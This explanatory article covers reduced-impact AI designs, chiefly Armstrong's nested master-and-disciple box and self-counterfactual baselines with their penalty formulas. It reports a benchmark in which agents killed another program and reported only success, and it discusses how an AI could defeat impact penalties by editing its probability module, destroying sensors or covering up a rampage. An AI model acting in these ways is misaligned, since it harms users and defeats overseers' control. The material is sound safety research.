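# Reduced-impact AI designs: nested agents, counterfactual baselines and their limits

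## What it means for an AI to have a reduced impact

A reduced-impact AI, also called a low-impact AI, is designed to finish a task with little effect on the rest of the world. AI safety researchers developed the idea in the early 2010s to get limited work out of very capable systems. Many other plans for controlling such systems depend on giving them the right values, which nobody knows how to write down in full. A reduced-impact AI would need only a task, a measure of how much it changes the world, and a motive to keep that measure low. Most of the work so far is theoretical.

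### Why an ordinary task is a problem

Even mundane goals can be dangerous when given to a very powerful AI. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives three examples: making paperclips, filtering spam from an email account, and curing one person's cancer. A weak AI will do these in roughly the ways people expect. A very powerful one could make more paperclips by seizing the Earth's resources than by running a factory well, stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy every cancer cell by killing the patient. None of these would be a malfunction, because each achieves the stated goal at least as well as the expected method, and the goal doesn't rule out the harm.

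Giving an AI a limited goal reduces its impact less than one might expect. A participant in the online reading group *Superintelligence 14* recalled the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that even an AI with the goal of making exactly ten paperclips could end up covering the universe with computing infrastructure. The AI can never be quite certain that it has made ten, so if it has no other goal, it has reason to keep adding sensors and recounting for even a slight increase in the probability.

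Present-day AI agents already cause side effects of this kind on a small scale. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClashBench*, gave 17 models tasks that needed a resource another task was already using. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and the other one failed. One agent, asked to start a training job, found the graphics processor busy, killed the program that was using it, and reported only that training was running. Instructing agents to leave existing tasks alone made such interference rarer but did not stop it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports lower rates for ordinary office work. Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also included a change the user had not authorised, or 4.1% when ambiguous requests are excluded. These results are evidence that competence at a task does not ensure that an agent leaves everything else alone, though killing a program is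 far less serious than seizing the Earth, and these agents were not maximising an explicit formula.

### Listing harms or limiting change

Forbidding specific harms is an unreliable way to limit an AI's impact. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to carry a box across a room, where the quickest route would knock over a vase of water. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and the designer may never think of the disruption that matters. A more powerful AI could disrupt more things, so the list of penalties would have to be longer.

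The alternative is to penalise change in general. In Arbital's encyclopedia article *Low impact*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky bases the case for this on the hope that "have few side effects" has a simple core, which an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training. Any list of bad effects, by contrast, depends on human values, which are complicated and can't be generated by a short rule. Yudkowsky's illustration is the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks keep filling a cauldron that is already full. Somebody can see that this is excessive without having a theory of what makes life good.

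Amodei and colleagues give two more reasons to reduce an AI's impact in general. Side effects are similar across very different tasks (knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning), so one solution might work for many machines. The present state of the world also partly reflects people's choices, so a random disturbance will more often be bad than good.

This second argument only works on average. A penalty on all change also penalizes changes that everyone would welcome, and a cure for cancer would bring many of them. The approach protects against harms nobody listed, but it also gives up some unlisted benefits. That seems a reasonable trade for a system that might be able to take over the world, provided the simple core exists. Yudkowsky presents its existence as a hope, and nobody has yet stated the core in a way that settles whether it exists.

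### The general form

Armstrong and Levinstein write the motivation of a reduced-impact AI as

U = u − μR.

The AI picks the plan that maximizes U = u − μR. The goal function u measures how well the AI does the task, the penalty function R measures how far the AI's activity changes the expected future, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

They require u to be bounded, meaning that it has a maximum, and they want a score near that maximum to be fairly easy to reach. Stuart Armstrong's 2013 post *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* has the simplest case: u is 1 if at least one paperclip gets made and 0 otherwise, so the expected value of u is just the probability of a paperclip. Armstrong sorted the possible outcomes into three kinds. With made-up figures, and μ set at 10, they compare like this:

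| Plan | Expected u | R | u − 10R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make a paperclip or two | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Take over the world to be sure of a paperclip | 0.9999 | 0.8 | −7.0001 |

The modest plan wins because u is bounded. Once the AI has a 98% chance of success, further effort can add at most 0.02 to its score, so even a small extra penalty outweighs the gain. If u instead counted paperclips without limit, and taking over the world yielded a million of them, that plan would score 1,000,000 − 8 and win easily. A larger μ would only raise the number of paperclips needed to make the takeover worthwhile.

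Bounding the goal is not enough. Without the last column, the takeover again has the highest score, by 0.0199. The result also depends on the weight μ. With these figures, the takeover scores highest if μ is below about 0.025, and the AI does nothing if μ is above 98. The range between these values is wide only because the figures are convenient. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that in a real case it might be very narrow or might not exist.

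The penalty R has no upper limit, so greater impact always increases the penalty. This creates its own hazard. Yudkowsky recalls a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. An AI with that penalty would have spent all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties and never started the task.

### Compared with what?

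An AI does not know the future, so at best it has a probability distribution over futures. This is a list of the ways things might go with a probability for each, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and a 70% chance of a dry day. R measures the distance between two such distributions, one for the world in which the AI acts and one for a baseline, the situation it is compared with. For example, if a town would have grown by 100 people without the AI and grows by 103 with it, the AI's effect is three people.

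*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews three baselines for measuring an AI's impact. The first is the state of the world when the AI started. This is the easiest to define but clearly wrong, because the world changes anyway and an AI with this baseline has a motive to stop it changing. It would resist changes made by other people as readily as it avoided making its own. The second is the world as it would have become if the AI had never acted. The third is the world as it will become if the AI stops acting from now on.

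The last two both require a definition of what it means for an AI to do nothing. Designers usually choose a null action, which counts as doing nothing, such as printing an empty message or leaving every motor still. A null action can still cause harm. Amodei and colleagues observe that a robot carrying a heavy box will drop it if the robot suddenly goes limp. Similarly, a self-driving car that does nothing on a bend leaves the road.

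The difference between the two worlds can also be imagined in three ways. Conditioning on an event means asking what to expect after learning that it happened. For example, learning that a barometer has fallen is a reason to think a storm is more likely. Intervening means asking what would follow from making the event happen. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. A counterfactual in the strict sense asks what would have happened if a past event had gone differently, such as if the barometer had not fallen. Naiff and Goel distinguish counterfactual reasoning, which concerns past events, from causal reasoning, which concerns future ones.

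A penalty that conditions on whether the AI is on, instead of intervening to switch it on or off, can penalize the AI for differences it did not cause. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and a company switches on its AI nine times out of ten in a boom and one time out of ten in a slump. Once on, the AI does nothing. The probability of a boom is still 0.9 given that the AI is on and 0.1 given that it is off, so a penalty that conditions would count a gap of 0.8 against the AI. If a coin flip decided whether to switch the AI on, both probabilities would be 0.5. Conditioning and intervening give the same answer when pure chance decides whether the AI runs, because nothing that affects the economy also affects the coin.

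Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, though they note that a causal or counterfactual version might be preferable. They can use the simple version because their AI's activation depends on a physical chance event. Allowing this simplification is a good part of the appeal of chance events in this literature.

### Why "no change" is the wrong target

Even with a baseline, the naive penalty fails because every action or inaction changes the later universe. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong's 2012 post, gives the example of a garden plant. Had the plant been a different species, it would have pushed different particles around, and within eight minutes the atoms in the sun would have been in different positions.

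Telling the AI to disturb as few things as possible does not help if every action disturbs every particle, because every action then gets the same penalty. A penalty that is the same for all plans does not change how they rank, so with the figures above, the AI would again choose the takeover.

So Armstrong and Levinstein set a weaker aim, which is to have no *important* impact. It hardly matters, for example, if the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would have been. They also want to excuse accidents that nobody could have predicted. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly as a result, and decides a very close election. The effect is huge, but any small event could have done the same, so they do not think it should count as high impact. They would count only the change the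 AI can predict beforehand.

In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky is uneasy about this and asks whether it would be acceptable for an AI to release a poison into the environment so long as it did not know who would be hurt.

A penalty on foreseeable change can ignore effects the AI can't predict and still catch harm to unknown people. Suppose a hurricane will strike one of a hundred coasts, each equally likely. If the AI's activity shifts the storm unpredictably, each coast still has a 1% chance of being hit, so the probabilities are the same with or without that activity. As Armstrong saw, the AI has to estimate the probabilities for each of these two worlds separately and then subtract, because if it asks directly whether the worlds will differ, it knows that they will. By contrast, a poison that will kill one unknown person in a hundred raises each person's risk by a percentage point and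 the expected death toll by one. The AI can foresee this without knowing who will die, so the penalty would catch the poison as long as the comparison includes deaths.

That condition requires someone, or some formula, to decide which differences are important. If the decision needs a full account of human values, the approach loses its promised simplicity. Proposals for R differ mostly in how they try to avoid needing such an account.

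### Where the idea came from

Armstrong, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out the early versions in blog posts. In the 2012 post, he reasoned that if an uncontrolled superintelligent AI is at large, its goal is the most important fact anyone could know about the future. Conversely, an AI has reduced impact when knowing about it hardly improves a forecast. In February 2013, he developed this idea into a worked example in which a bomb destroys both the AI and its paperclip. In a post that November, *Reduced impact AI*, he considered how to get something useful from such an AI, in this case help with aiming a laser at a comet.

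Bostrom called the approach "domesticity". In *Superintelligence* (2014) it is one of four ways of choosing an AI's motives, and the standard example is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. In a passage that the philosopher John Danaher quotes in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), Bostrom writes that the system should want to "confine itself to acting on a small scale, within a narrow context". Danaher cautioned that the AI's understanding of a small impact would have to match ours, itself a serious engineering problem.

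*Concrete Problems* brought the subject to a wider audience in 2016, listing side effects first among five research problems and using an office cleaning robot as its example instead of a superintelligence. Armstrong and Levinstein's paper is dated 2015, but Armstrong announced it only in May 2017, in the post *Paper on reduced impact ideas*, as a write-up of the earlier proposals. Later researchers mostly worked with simulated agents that choose one action at a time. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), comparison with inaction became the usual method in that work. Some researchers have also changed the formula. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, ranks low impact above the task and below obedience to shutdown, with weights far enough apart that the higher goal always takes priority.

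Yudkowsky judged that critics had "mostly shot down" Armstrong's early suggestions, but that this was still progress compared with staring at the problem. Two of the designs from that period use the same formula but get their baseline from different places. In the nested design, a master AI only writes the code of a disciple AI, and a chance event then determines whether the disciple runs. In the self-counterfactual design, a single AI compares the world containing its own activity with a modelled world in which it never ran.

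## The nested design: one AI writes another and a coin decides whether it runs

Armstrong gave his fullest account of the nested design in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*. The design is a thought experiment and isn't meant to be realistic. He wanted readers to tell him why it wouldn't work in principle, and was less interested for the moment in whether anyone could build it. He was testing the idea that a very capable AI might have no motive to do more than make a paperclip, even with everything it needs to take over the universe within reach.

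### The setup

The experiment takes place in a box. Inside are two AIs, an antimatter bomb, and any machinery that might help with making paperclips or conquering the universe. A chaotically moving cloud of antimatter gas surrounds the box. One of the AIs, the master, runs from the start. It has no manipulators, and all it can do is write source code for the other AI, the disciple, which is off. The experiment follows a timetable:

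| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The master begins writing the disciple's source code, and stores the result. |
| 30 minutes | A random process X outputs 1 or 0 with equal probability. If X=1, the code goes into the disciple, which starts running unless the code is empty. If X=0, nothing happens. |
| 60 minutes | The bomb destroys everything in the box, including any paperclip. |
| 120 minutes onwards | The penalty covers this part of the future. |

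Armstrong intended the gas and the bomb to erase small changes, not to contain the disciple. After the explosion, anyone who wanted to know whether the box had held a paperclip would have to work backwards through the chaotic motion of the gas, so making one has almost no predictable effect on the later world. Armstrong assumed that the disciple could easily get out and spread across the universe if it wanted to, and it would have half an hour to do so before the explosion, but leaving the box to take over would have an enormous predictable effect.

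The master chooses the code that maximises u − R. (The weight μ is 1 here, because Armstrong adjusted the size of R instead.) The goal function u is again 1 for at least one paperclip and 0 for none. To calculate R, the master forecasts the world from two hours on, once supposing that X=1 and once supposing that X=0. For each possible future f, it takes the difference between the two probabilities, ignores the sign, and adds up the results:

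R = Σ |P(f | X=1) − P(f | X=0)|

Armstrong's own version is an integral, and it allows some futures to count for more than others. The sum above counts them all equally.

R must leave out the first two hours because a complete history of the world includes the value of X, so no complete history is possible under both results. If R compared complete histories, every program, even an empty one, would get the maximum penalty of 2, and the penalty would no longer favour any program over another. When the comparison starts later, two different pasts can lead to the same future.

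### What the master supervises

The master supervises the disciple only by writing it. It doesn't watch the disciple, gets no reports from it, and can't correct or stop it. Half an hour after the disciple starts, the bomb destroys them both.

The master can therefore exercise control only in advance, by forecasting what a given program would do. In the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong explained that the master is penalized for the predictable consequences of the particular disciple it chooses to make. The disciple needs no penalty of its own and no concept of impact. It could be a simple program that bends a piece of wire and switches itself off.

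One reader of that post worried that the disciple would have an incentive to evade its rules. Armstrong answered that the master would check beforehand that the disciple was likely to behave, and would not make the disciple more powerful than itself if there was a risk of misbehavior. He conceded that this moves the risk to the master, but thought the master's requirements were much less vulnerable than most. The reader replied that the risk lies in the choice of those requirements. The master would make sure the disciple met them but would not judge whether they were good, and a terrible plan might still satisfy them.

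The reader was right that the master can't make up for a badly chosen penalty, but moving the risk to the master may still make it easier to manage. The designers have to get only one AI's motives right, and that AI can't act on the world directly. The disadvantage is that nobody can correct a bad forecast. An AI that acted one step at a time could notice unexpected effects and stop, but the master makes a single decision and never learns how it turned out.

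### Why a coin decides

Another reader of the 2012 post asked why the setup needed to be so complicated, and proposed trying it in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The disciple would control a five-by-five patch of the grid. The master would choose the disciple's program, run the whole grid with and without it, and count the cells that ended up different. Armstrong thought this might work in theory, but the results might be too chaotic to be much use.

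Nobody can run history twice, so the design uses a coin to create two possible futures that differ at one known point. The master can forecast both before either happens. A medical trial similarly uses a coin to decide who gets the drug, so that nothing else differs systematically between the two groups. But a trial compares results from many patients, whereas the master compares two forecasts, only one of which will come true. Armstrong's original plan also had a second, identical box with no AI for comparison, but he dropped it because it no longer seemed necessary.

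Armstrong put the chance event in the future because he thought it would be "asking for trouble" to have a working AI imagine the universe if nobody had turned it on. The master doesn't have to imagine this, because it runs whichever way the coin falls and finishes its work before the toss. It has to forecast what will happen if X comes up 0, which is the same kind of problem as forecasting what will happen if it rains tomorrow. An AI that had to work out what the world would be like if it had never run would need to set aside a great deal of evidence that it is running. A commenter suggested doing without the master and disciple, and having a single AI compare the world with a model in which a resistor replaced the AI. Armstrong said that he would like to use something like this, but that it seemed a lot harder to specify.

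The design also makes all of the disciple's influence depend on one switch. The designers only have to point the master to one physical event and tell it which result starts the disciple, without defining what the absence of an AI means. If X=0, the disciple never starts, so nothing it might have done can affect the baseline.

The master runs whether X is 1 or 0, so its own existence, including the electricity it uses and the fact that researchers have built it, adds nothing to R. But the penalty also misses any harm the master does before the toss, because it covers only effects that depend on X. If the master could signal to someone outside by varying its power consumption before the toss, the effects would be the same under both results, and R would be zero however serious they were. Armstrong assumes that the master can't affect the world except through the switch, so the design relies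 on containing the master, though not the disciple.

*Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015) recommended chance events as a general tool for controlling AI. The designer picks an event that the AI can't manipulate, makes the thing that matters depend on it, and defines the counterfactual as the event turning out the other way. The event could even be in the past, if the result was recorded but nobody has revealed it yet. This suggests that the date of the coin toss matters less than whether the AI knows the result when it decides.

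The researcher Nate Soares pointed out a limit to this method. Suppose an AI is playing against a copy of itself, and each has to choose whether to cooperate. To evaluate defecting, the AI needs to know whether its copy would also defect, and it isn't obvious how a random event could settle that. Armstrong replied that he had meant the method only for events that could have gone differently, not for counterfactuals about an agent's own decisions. The coin defines what it means for the disciple not to run, but the master still has to work out what would follow from writing one program instead of another, which is a counterfactual about its own decision. This is probably harmless with a single master in a sealed box, but it could matter if another copy of the master were making the same decision elsewhere.

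Armstrong dropped the disciple within a year. In *Reduced impact AI*, as in the later paper with Levinstein, the chance event is a signal on a slightly noisy wire, and it switches on the AI whose impact the designers want to limit. This is simpler, but once the AI is running, it can tell that the signal got through. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, it has to reason from what was known before it started, and Armstrong bans it from drawing conclusions from the fact that it exists. He thought this should work for an AI that can simulate physics, since a blocked signal is an ordinary physical event. If so, the second AI was never essential. But the master in the nested design never needs the ban, which is a real advantage if Armstrong was wrong.

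### An example with four futures

Suppose that the master sorts everything that could happen after two hours into four kinds of future. The figures are invented:

| Kind of future | If X=0 | If X=1, modest disciple | If X=1, world-seizing disciple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.005 |
| Rapid growth | 0.300 | 0.310 | 0.003 |
| Recession | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.002 |
| AI takeover | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.990 |

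The modest disciple changes two of the probabilities by 0.01 each, so R is 0.02. If it runs, it has a 98% chance of making a paperclip. Since it runs only half the time, the expected value of u is 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, and the program scores 0.49 − 0.02 = 0.47.

For the world-seizing disciple, the four differences are 0.495, 0.297, 0.197 and 0.989, so R is 1.978. If it runs, it has a 99.99% chance of making a paperclip. The program scores about 0.50 − 1.978, or −1.48. An empty program makes no paperclips and changes nothing, so it scores 0. The modest disciple scores highest of the three, so the master writes that one.

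The coin toss halves the expected value of u but doesn't change R, because R compares what follows from each result and doesn't depend on how likely each result was.

The modest disciple would do even better in Armstrong's setup, because R is exactly 0 if the master can't trace the effects of a paperclip through the exploding gas. The example uses 0.02 to represent a master that can predict some small difference. Any such difference makes the empty program more attractive, which is why Armstrong expected that a master cleverer than planned would do nothing.

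The example also shows two weaknesses of this particular penalty. A sum of this kind can't exceed 2, although R has no upper limit in general. The penalty also does almost nothing to discourage further damage by a disciple that has taken over the world, because that disciple has already incurred nearly all of it.

The other weakness is that R does not depend on which futures become more likely. A reckless disciple might move one percentage point from steady growth to takeover, giving probabilities of 0.490, 0.300, 0.199 and 0.011. Its R is 0.02, the same as for the modest disciple, although it makes a takeover eleven times as likely. If it had a 99% chance of making a paperclip instead of 98%, it would score 0.475 and the master would prefer it. Armstrong's weights could fix this by making takeovers count for more, but then the designers would be listing harms again, which the approach was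 supposed to avoid. Treating all futures alike does have one benefit. In reply to a commenter, Armstrong argued that the penalty for an unnoticed takeover would be as large as for an open one, as long as the master could tell it apart from no takeover.

### A fair coin or a rare failure

In the 2012 version, which has no bomb, the master sends the disciple's code down a wire, and a chance event with a small probability erases it on the way. If the code survives, the disciple can move freely around an open factory, and u rises with each paperclip up to a thousand. Armstrong set aside the question of how society would react to news of a successful reduced-impact AI. The 2013 box makes that question easier to set aside, since nobody outside learns what happened.

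The AI does more work when a rare failure, rather than a fair coin, determines whether the disciple runs. With a wire that fails one time in a thousand, the modest disciple in the example would score 0.999 × 0.98 − 0.02, or about 0.96, with the same R as before. Armstrong and Levinstein also want X to be almost certain because people who have built an AI will want to use it.

The problem is how people would behave on the rare occasion when the AI isn't switched on. *Humans get different counterfactuals*, a post from March 2015, considers a signal that almost always switches an AI on, and describes two ways people might react when it doesn't. They might conclude that all their models of the world are wrong and start behaving wildly, or they might feel embarrassed and turn the AI on anyway.

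Either reaction would spoil the baseline, and trying again could remove the penalty. Suppose that, in the example, people who saw X=0 would soon load the master's program themselves nine times out of ten. The forecast for X=0 would then usually include the disciple's effects, and the penalty on the world-seizing disciple would fall from 1.978 to about 0.198. If they were certain to load it, the two forecasts would match and R would be zero for every program. The world-seizing disciple would then score highest because it is slightly more reliable at making paperclips.

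In a comment on Armstrong's 2015 post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a further reason to avoid very unlikely events. An AI that has to suppose something almost impossible has happened may form strange beliefs, such as that its whole picture of the world is an illusion. Christiano thought it better to use reasonably likely events, and either result of a fair coin toss is likely enough.

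*Humans get different counterfactuals* offers a compromise with two successive chance events. The first lets the signal through 99% of the time, and the second almost always does, blocking, say, one signal in a million. People can't tell which event blocked a signal, but the AI defines its counterfactual by the second one only. After any failure, the chance that the first event was responsible is about 99.99%. People would therefore treat the failure as ordinary bad luck that they had planned for, and they could commit beforehand to not trying again.

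This recovers nearly all of the work that a fair coin wastes. Either way, the baseline depends on people keeping their commitment, and with a fair coin the researchers would have to resist trying again half the time.

### What the argument assumes

Armstrong pointed out his assumptions as he went along, and claimed only that the design should work if they all hold. He did not rely on secrecy: the AI may know every detail of the setup. He did rely on the following:

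- The master cannot unravel chaos. If it could calculate how the motion of the gas depends on events in the box, even a single paperclip would change its forecasts.
- X is random and reveals nothing else about the world. Armstrong's example of a bad X is one chosen by a politician who has promised to pick 1. X=0 would then be evidence that something had happened to the politician, such as a brain tumour, and R would include differences that have nothing to do with the disciple. A reader added that anyone who knew the value of X in advance could blackmail the AI. Armstrong's answer was to make X as random as possible, ideally by using a quantum event.
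- The master understands physics well enough to identify the box, X and the relevant part of the future in the real world, and to go on doing so if its theories change. It also can't do anything that physics as we know it rules out.
- The master cannot directly change its goal function, its penalty function or the module that estimates probabilities.
- Nobody observes the box during the experiment, and the paperclip doesn't survive it.

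The assumption about self-modification is there because R, unusually for part of a goal, depends on the master's own probability estimates as well as on the state of the world. A master that could edit its probability module might make R zero by making the module always give the same forecast for X=1 and X=0. Armstrong suggested defining the module by its code, so that R would refer to what that code would output even if the master's own module later changed.

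An AI committed to low impact should keep its future versions committed to it too, but Armstrong and Levinstein do not find this argument fully reassuring. They warn against defining the module as whatever comes out of a particular box, since something could physically alter the box. The nested design seems especially exposed to this because the disciple, unlike the master, may have manipulators, and it spends half an hour in the master's box.

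Armstrong stated the last assumption only after a commenter found a problem. If anyone could find out whether the disciple had made a paperclip, the news might encourage more AI research and so change the future. The disciple would then have reason to destroy any sensors, or to wait until a few seconds before the explosion to make its paperclip. The commenter thought this a fairly harmless way for an AI to fail. Armstrong added a note to the post saying that nobody would observe the AIs and that the explosion would destroy the paperclip. This answers the objection, but the design then produces nothing anyone can use, and Armstrong left getting useful work out of it as the next step.

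## The self-counterfactual design: an AI compares the world with one in which it never ran

### The case for a single AI

In the 2013 discussion under *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, a commenter called Manfred suggested that a single AI could compare the world with one in which a resistor replaced it. A resistor is a passive component that turns electric current into heat, so it fills the AI's place in the circuit without deciding anything. The AI would calculate R from the comparison and maximise u − R.

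The proposal has several advantages. The resistor model measures the difference the whole machine makes, which is what people worried about a powerful AI want to know. None of the AI's actions escape the penalty the way the master's own actions do, so safety would no longer depend on sealing off a master. A single AI can also recalculate R as it works, which a master can't.

Armstrong liked the idea but expected it to be harder to specify, because it depends on how the past could have gone differently rather than on what will follow from a future chance event.

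If the baseline is a world with a resistor in place of the AI, the AI has to explain how the resistor got there before it can forecast anything. If the resistor replaced the AI overnight, the researchers will find their machine gone and call the police. If it was there all along, a laboratory spent years and millions of dollars building a resistor. Either way, the baseline contains something much odder than a new paperclip. An AI that wanted its own world to resemble this baseline might have a reason to make the researchers call the police.

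Manfred expected that measuring the difference between the two worlds would be the hard part. With an obvious measure, such as the overlap between two probability distributions, R could be low for a plan with a small probability of an enormous impact. But the nested design has the same weakness, as the example of the reckless disciple showed, so the weakness is no reason to prefer two AIs to one.

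### Ways of taking the AI out of the world

In research on causation, a standard way to make such suppositions precise is to draw the world as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, cut the arrows that lead into one variable, and set that variable by hand. Everything earlier stays the same, and only the variable's consequences change. This is called surgery on a causal model, and setting an action to a is usually written "do(a)".

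For an AI, the natural place to cut is at the output. From a chosen moment, the wires leaving the AI carry the null action, whatever the AI computes. This removes the strange history, because the laboratory in the counterfactual world still built a working AI. The designers have to specify which wires are the outputs, when the cut happens and what the null action is.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to decide which of a software agent's actions should carry a price. An action has side effects if, compared with a safe default called the null action, it changes the probabilities for at least one item on an agreed list, such as financial ledgers or security permissions, and the agent cannot freely undo the change by itself. A contract fixes the null action in advance, because an operator who could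 choose it after seeing the price would pick the one that made the price lowest. The paper compares one action at a time, but a penalty on an AI's whole existence needs the same precaution, because the choice of null action also determines how large R will be.

In 2012, a commenter called wedrifid described another replacement in the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Suppose that an AI built to answer questions gives the answer A. In the baseline, a program takes the AI's place, runs a billion instructions that do nothing, and then prints A. The AI picks the strategy that makes the real world differ least from the baseline. Both worlds contain the answer, so its consequences cancel out and only the side effects of producing it count. If the AI could find A either on its own processor or by breaking into several supercomputers, the design would penalize the break-in. The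 designers also don't need to forecast how people would react to getting no answer, because people get A in both worlds. But the design doesn't penalize the answer itself, however harmful it is.

In the same discussion, Christiano suggested passing all the AI's actions through a switch controlled by a quantum measurement X. The AI runs whatever the result, but if X=0, the switch physically stops its actions from having any effect.

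Armstrong's own single-AI version, the activation wire, keeps the nested design's chance event, X, but removes the master. X occurs one step earlier and determines whether the only AI ever starts. In *Reduced impact AI*, X is something like an electron travelling down the wire, and Armstrong and Levinstein send the signal through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it.

| Version | What is in the AI's place in the baseline | What the designers have to specify |
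|---|---|---|
| Resistor | A passive component | How and when it got there |
| Surgery | The AI, with its outputs set to the null action | The outputs, the time of the cut and the null action |
| wedrifid's program | An inert program that prints the same answer | What counts as the answer |
| Christiano's switch | The AI, running but unable to affect anything | The switch and X |
| Activation wire | The AI, never switched on | The wire and X |

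Using the wire largely resolves Armstrong's objection to the resistor. X is in the past by the time the AI considers it, but it is a physical event that could easily have gone the other way. The baseline is also an ordinary world, in which somebody pressed a button and nothing happened. The AI still has to identify X in the real world. A commenter warned that it might misidentify X or itself, and Armstrong agreed that the whole method would then fail.

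The designers also have to keep the launch quiet. If journalists film it, everyone will know whether it worked, and no plan can make the two futures alike. Armstrong's design therefore puts the AI in a room where it can move around and has tools to do whatever it wants. After an hour, the designers overwrite its mind and shake the room vigorously. Armstrong and Levinstein explain that such a box is meant to stop people from seeing that the AI is active, not to confine it. Any visible impact then comes from the AI's decisions and not from its mere existence.

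### A detection test fifty years later

Armstrong combined the wire with a new penalty. If investigators come back in 50 years and find no evidence that someone ever existed, that person probably had very little impact. He applied the same test to an AI.

Let S be the state of the world 50 years from now. Armstrong defined it as the position and velocity of every particle in a slice of spacetime about a metre thick that everything must cross to reach the later future. The measurements must contain some noise, because in a deterministic universe perfect measurements would let a sufficiently powerful mind calculate the whole past, including whether the AI ran.

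The test compares how probable S would be if the AI had run with how probable it would be if it hadn't:

P(S|X) / P(S|¬X)

A ratio of 1 means seeing S is no evidence about whether the AI ran, while a ratio of 100 means seeing S multiplies the odds that it ran by 100.

The AI can't inspect the future, and an investigator no cleverer than the AI might be easy to fool. Armstrong therefore used two probability modules. P is an idealised module with almost unlimited time and memory, while P′ is the limited one that the AI really has. He assumed that P′ could make sensible estimates of what P would conclude, much as a student can guess that a professor would solve a problem without being able to solve it. The AI then picks the action that maximises

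E′(u) − λE′[P(S|X,B) / P(S|¬X,B)].

E′ is the average under P′, B is the background information available before the AI started, and λ has the same function as the weight μ.

The four-future example used for the nested design shows how the ratio behaves. Suppose that the investigator can see only which kind of future has come about. The running AI weights each ratio by the probability of that future under its plan:

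| Kind of future | Probability if X=0 | Probability under modest plan | Ratio | Probability under takeover plan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Rapid growth | 0.300 | 0.310 | 1.03 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Recession | 0.199 | 0.199 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| AI takeover | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.990 | 990 |
| **Weighted average** | | | **1.0005** | | **980** |

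A plan that left all four probabilities unchanged would have a ratio of 1 in every row and so an average of exactly 1. No plan can do better. Writing p₁ for the probability of a future if the AI runs and p₀ for its probability if it doesn't, the average works out as

Σ p₁²/p₀ = 1 + Σ (p₁ − p₀)²/p₀,

and none of the terms in the last sum can be negative.

The choice of weights matters because weighting the ratios by p₀ instead would make the penalty the same for every plan, including the takeover. Each term would be p₀ × p₁/p₀ = p₁, and these terms always add up to 1.

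The ratio corrects two faults of the penalty Armstrong used in the nested design, which added up the differences in probability. That sum could never exceed 2, but the ratio has no upper limit. If a takeover were ten times less likely without the AI, the takeover plan's average ratio would rise from 980 to about 9,800. The sum also gave the same penalty, 0.02, to the modest disciple and the reckless disciple, even though the reckless disciple moved one percentage point of probability from steady growth to takeover. Under the ratio, the reckless plan averages about 1.1002, and its excess over 1 is almost 190 times the modest plan's.

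However, the reckless plan gets this larger penalty because a takeover is rare without the AI, not because a takeover is bad. Making an equally rare medical breakthrough one percentage point more likely would bring the same penalty. Removing a rare future adds very little to the penalty. If a wonderful outcome had a probability of 0.001 and the AI eliminated it, the average would rise by only about 0.001.

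The result also depends on how much the investigator can see. If it can distinguish only four broad kinds of future, a paperclip hardly shows up. If it has a record of every particle, it might be able to tell that the AI had run however little the AI did, and then every plan would have a huge penalty. Armstrong expected that for most values of λ the AI would either ignore the penalty or do nothing, and he wasn't sure what would happen at values in between.

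Armstrong and Levinstein tried to solve this by measuring how much evidence the investigator needs. They imagine giving P a growing random sample of the data in S until the expected ratio, or its inverse, exceeds 10, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. An AI that had taken over the world would leave traces almost everywhere, so a tiny sample would expose it. If the AI had only made one paperclip, P might need nearly all the data. As printed, their R is the proportion of data needed, which is highest for the least detectable AI. To work as a penalty, R would have to be highest for the most detectable AI, for example by being defined as 1 minus that proportion.

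A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong thought this would be extremely hard to hide from an intelligence greater than the AI's own. The AI would have to recreate 49 years of art and engineering, make new people with false memories, and overtake the light that had already left the solar system. The designers could also make the slice thicker, or require more precise data far from Earth.

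This seems a good answer for a rampage, but a smaller harm might leave no trace even without a cover-up. Armstrong and Levinstein's example of low impact is someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and appears in no surviving record. The test would give the same result if somebody had murdered that person. Armstrong mentioned that an AI could make people's deaths more pleasant in ways nobody could detect later, but it could presumably also make them more painful without detection. The commenter added that the AI could simulate humans without restriction. If the simulated people suffered and the AI then deleted them, the test might again find nothing.

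### Reasoning about X=0 while running

A running AI knows that its signal got through, so if it uses everything it knows, it assigns a blocked signal a probability of zero. The probability of rain given a blocked signal is the probability of rain and a blocked signal together, divided by the probability of a blocked signal. Both numbers are zero, so the result is undefined. The AI could then fill in any forecast for the baseline, including one that matched its own plan and made the penalty disappear.

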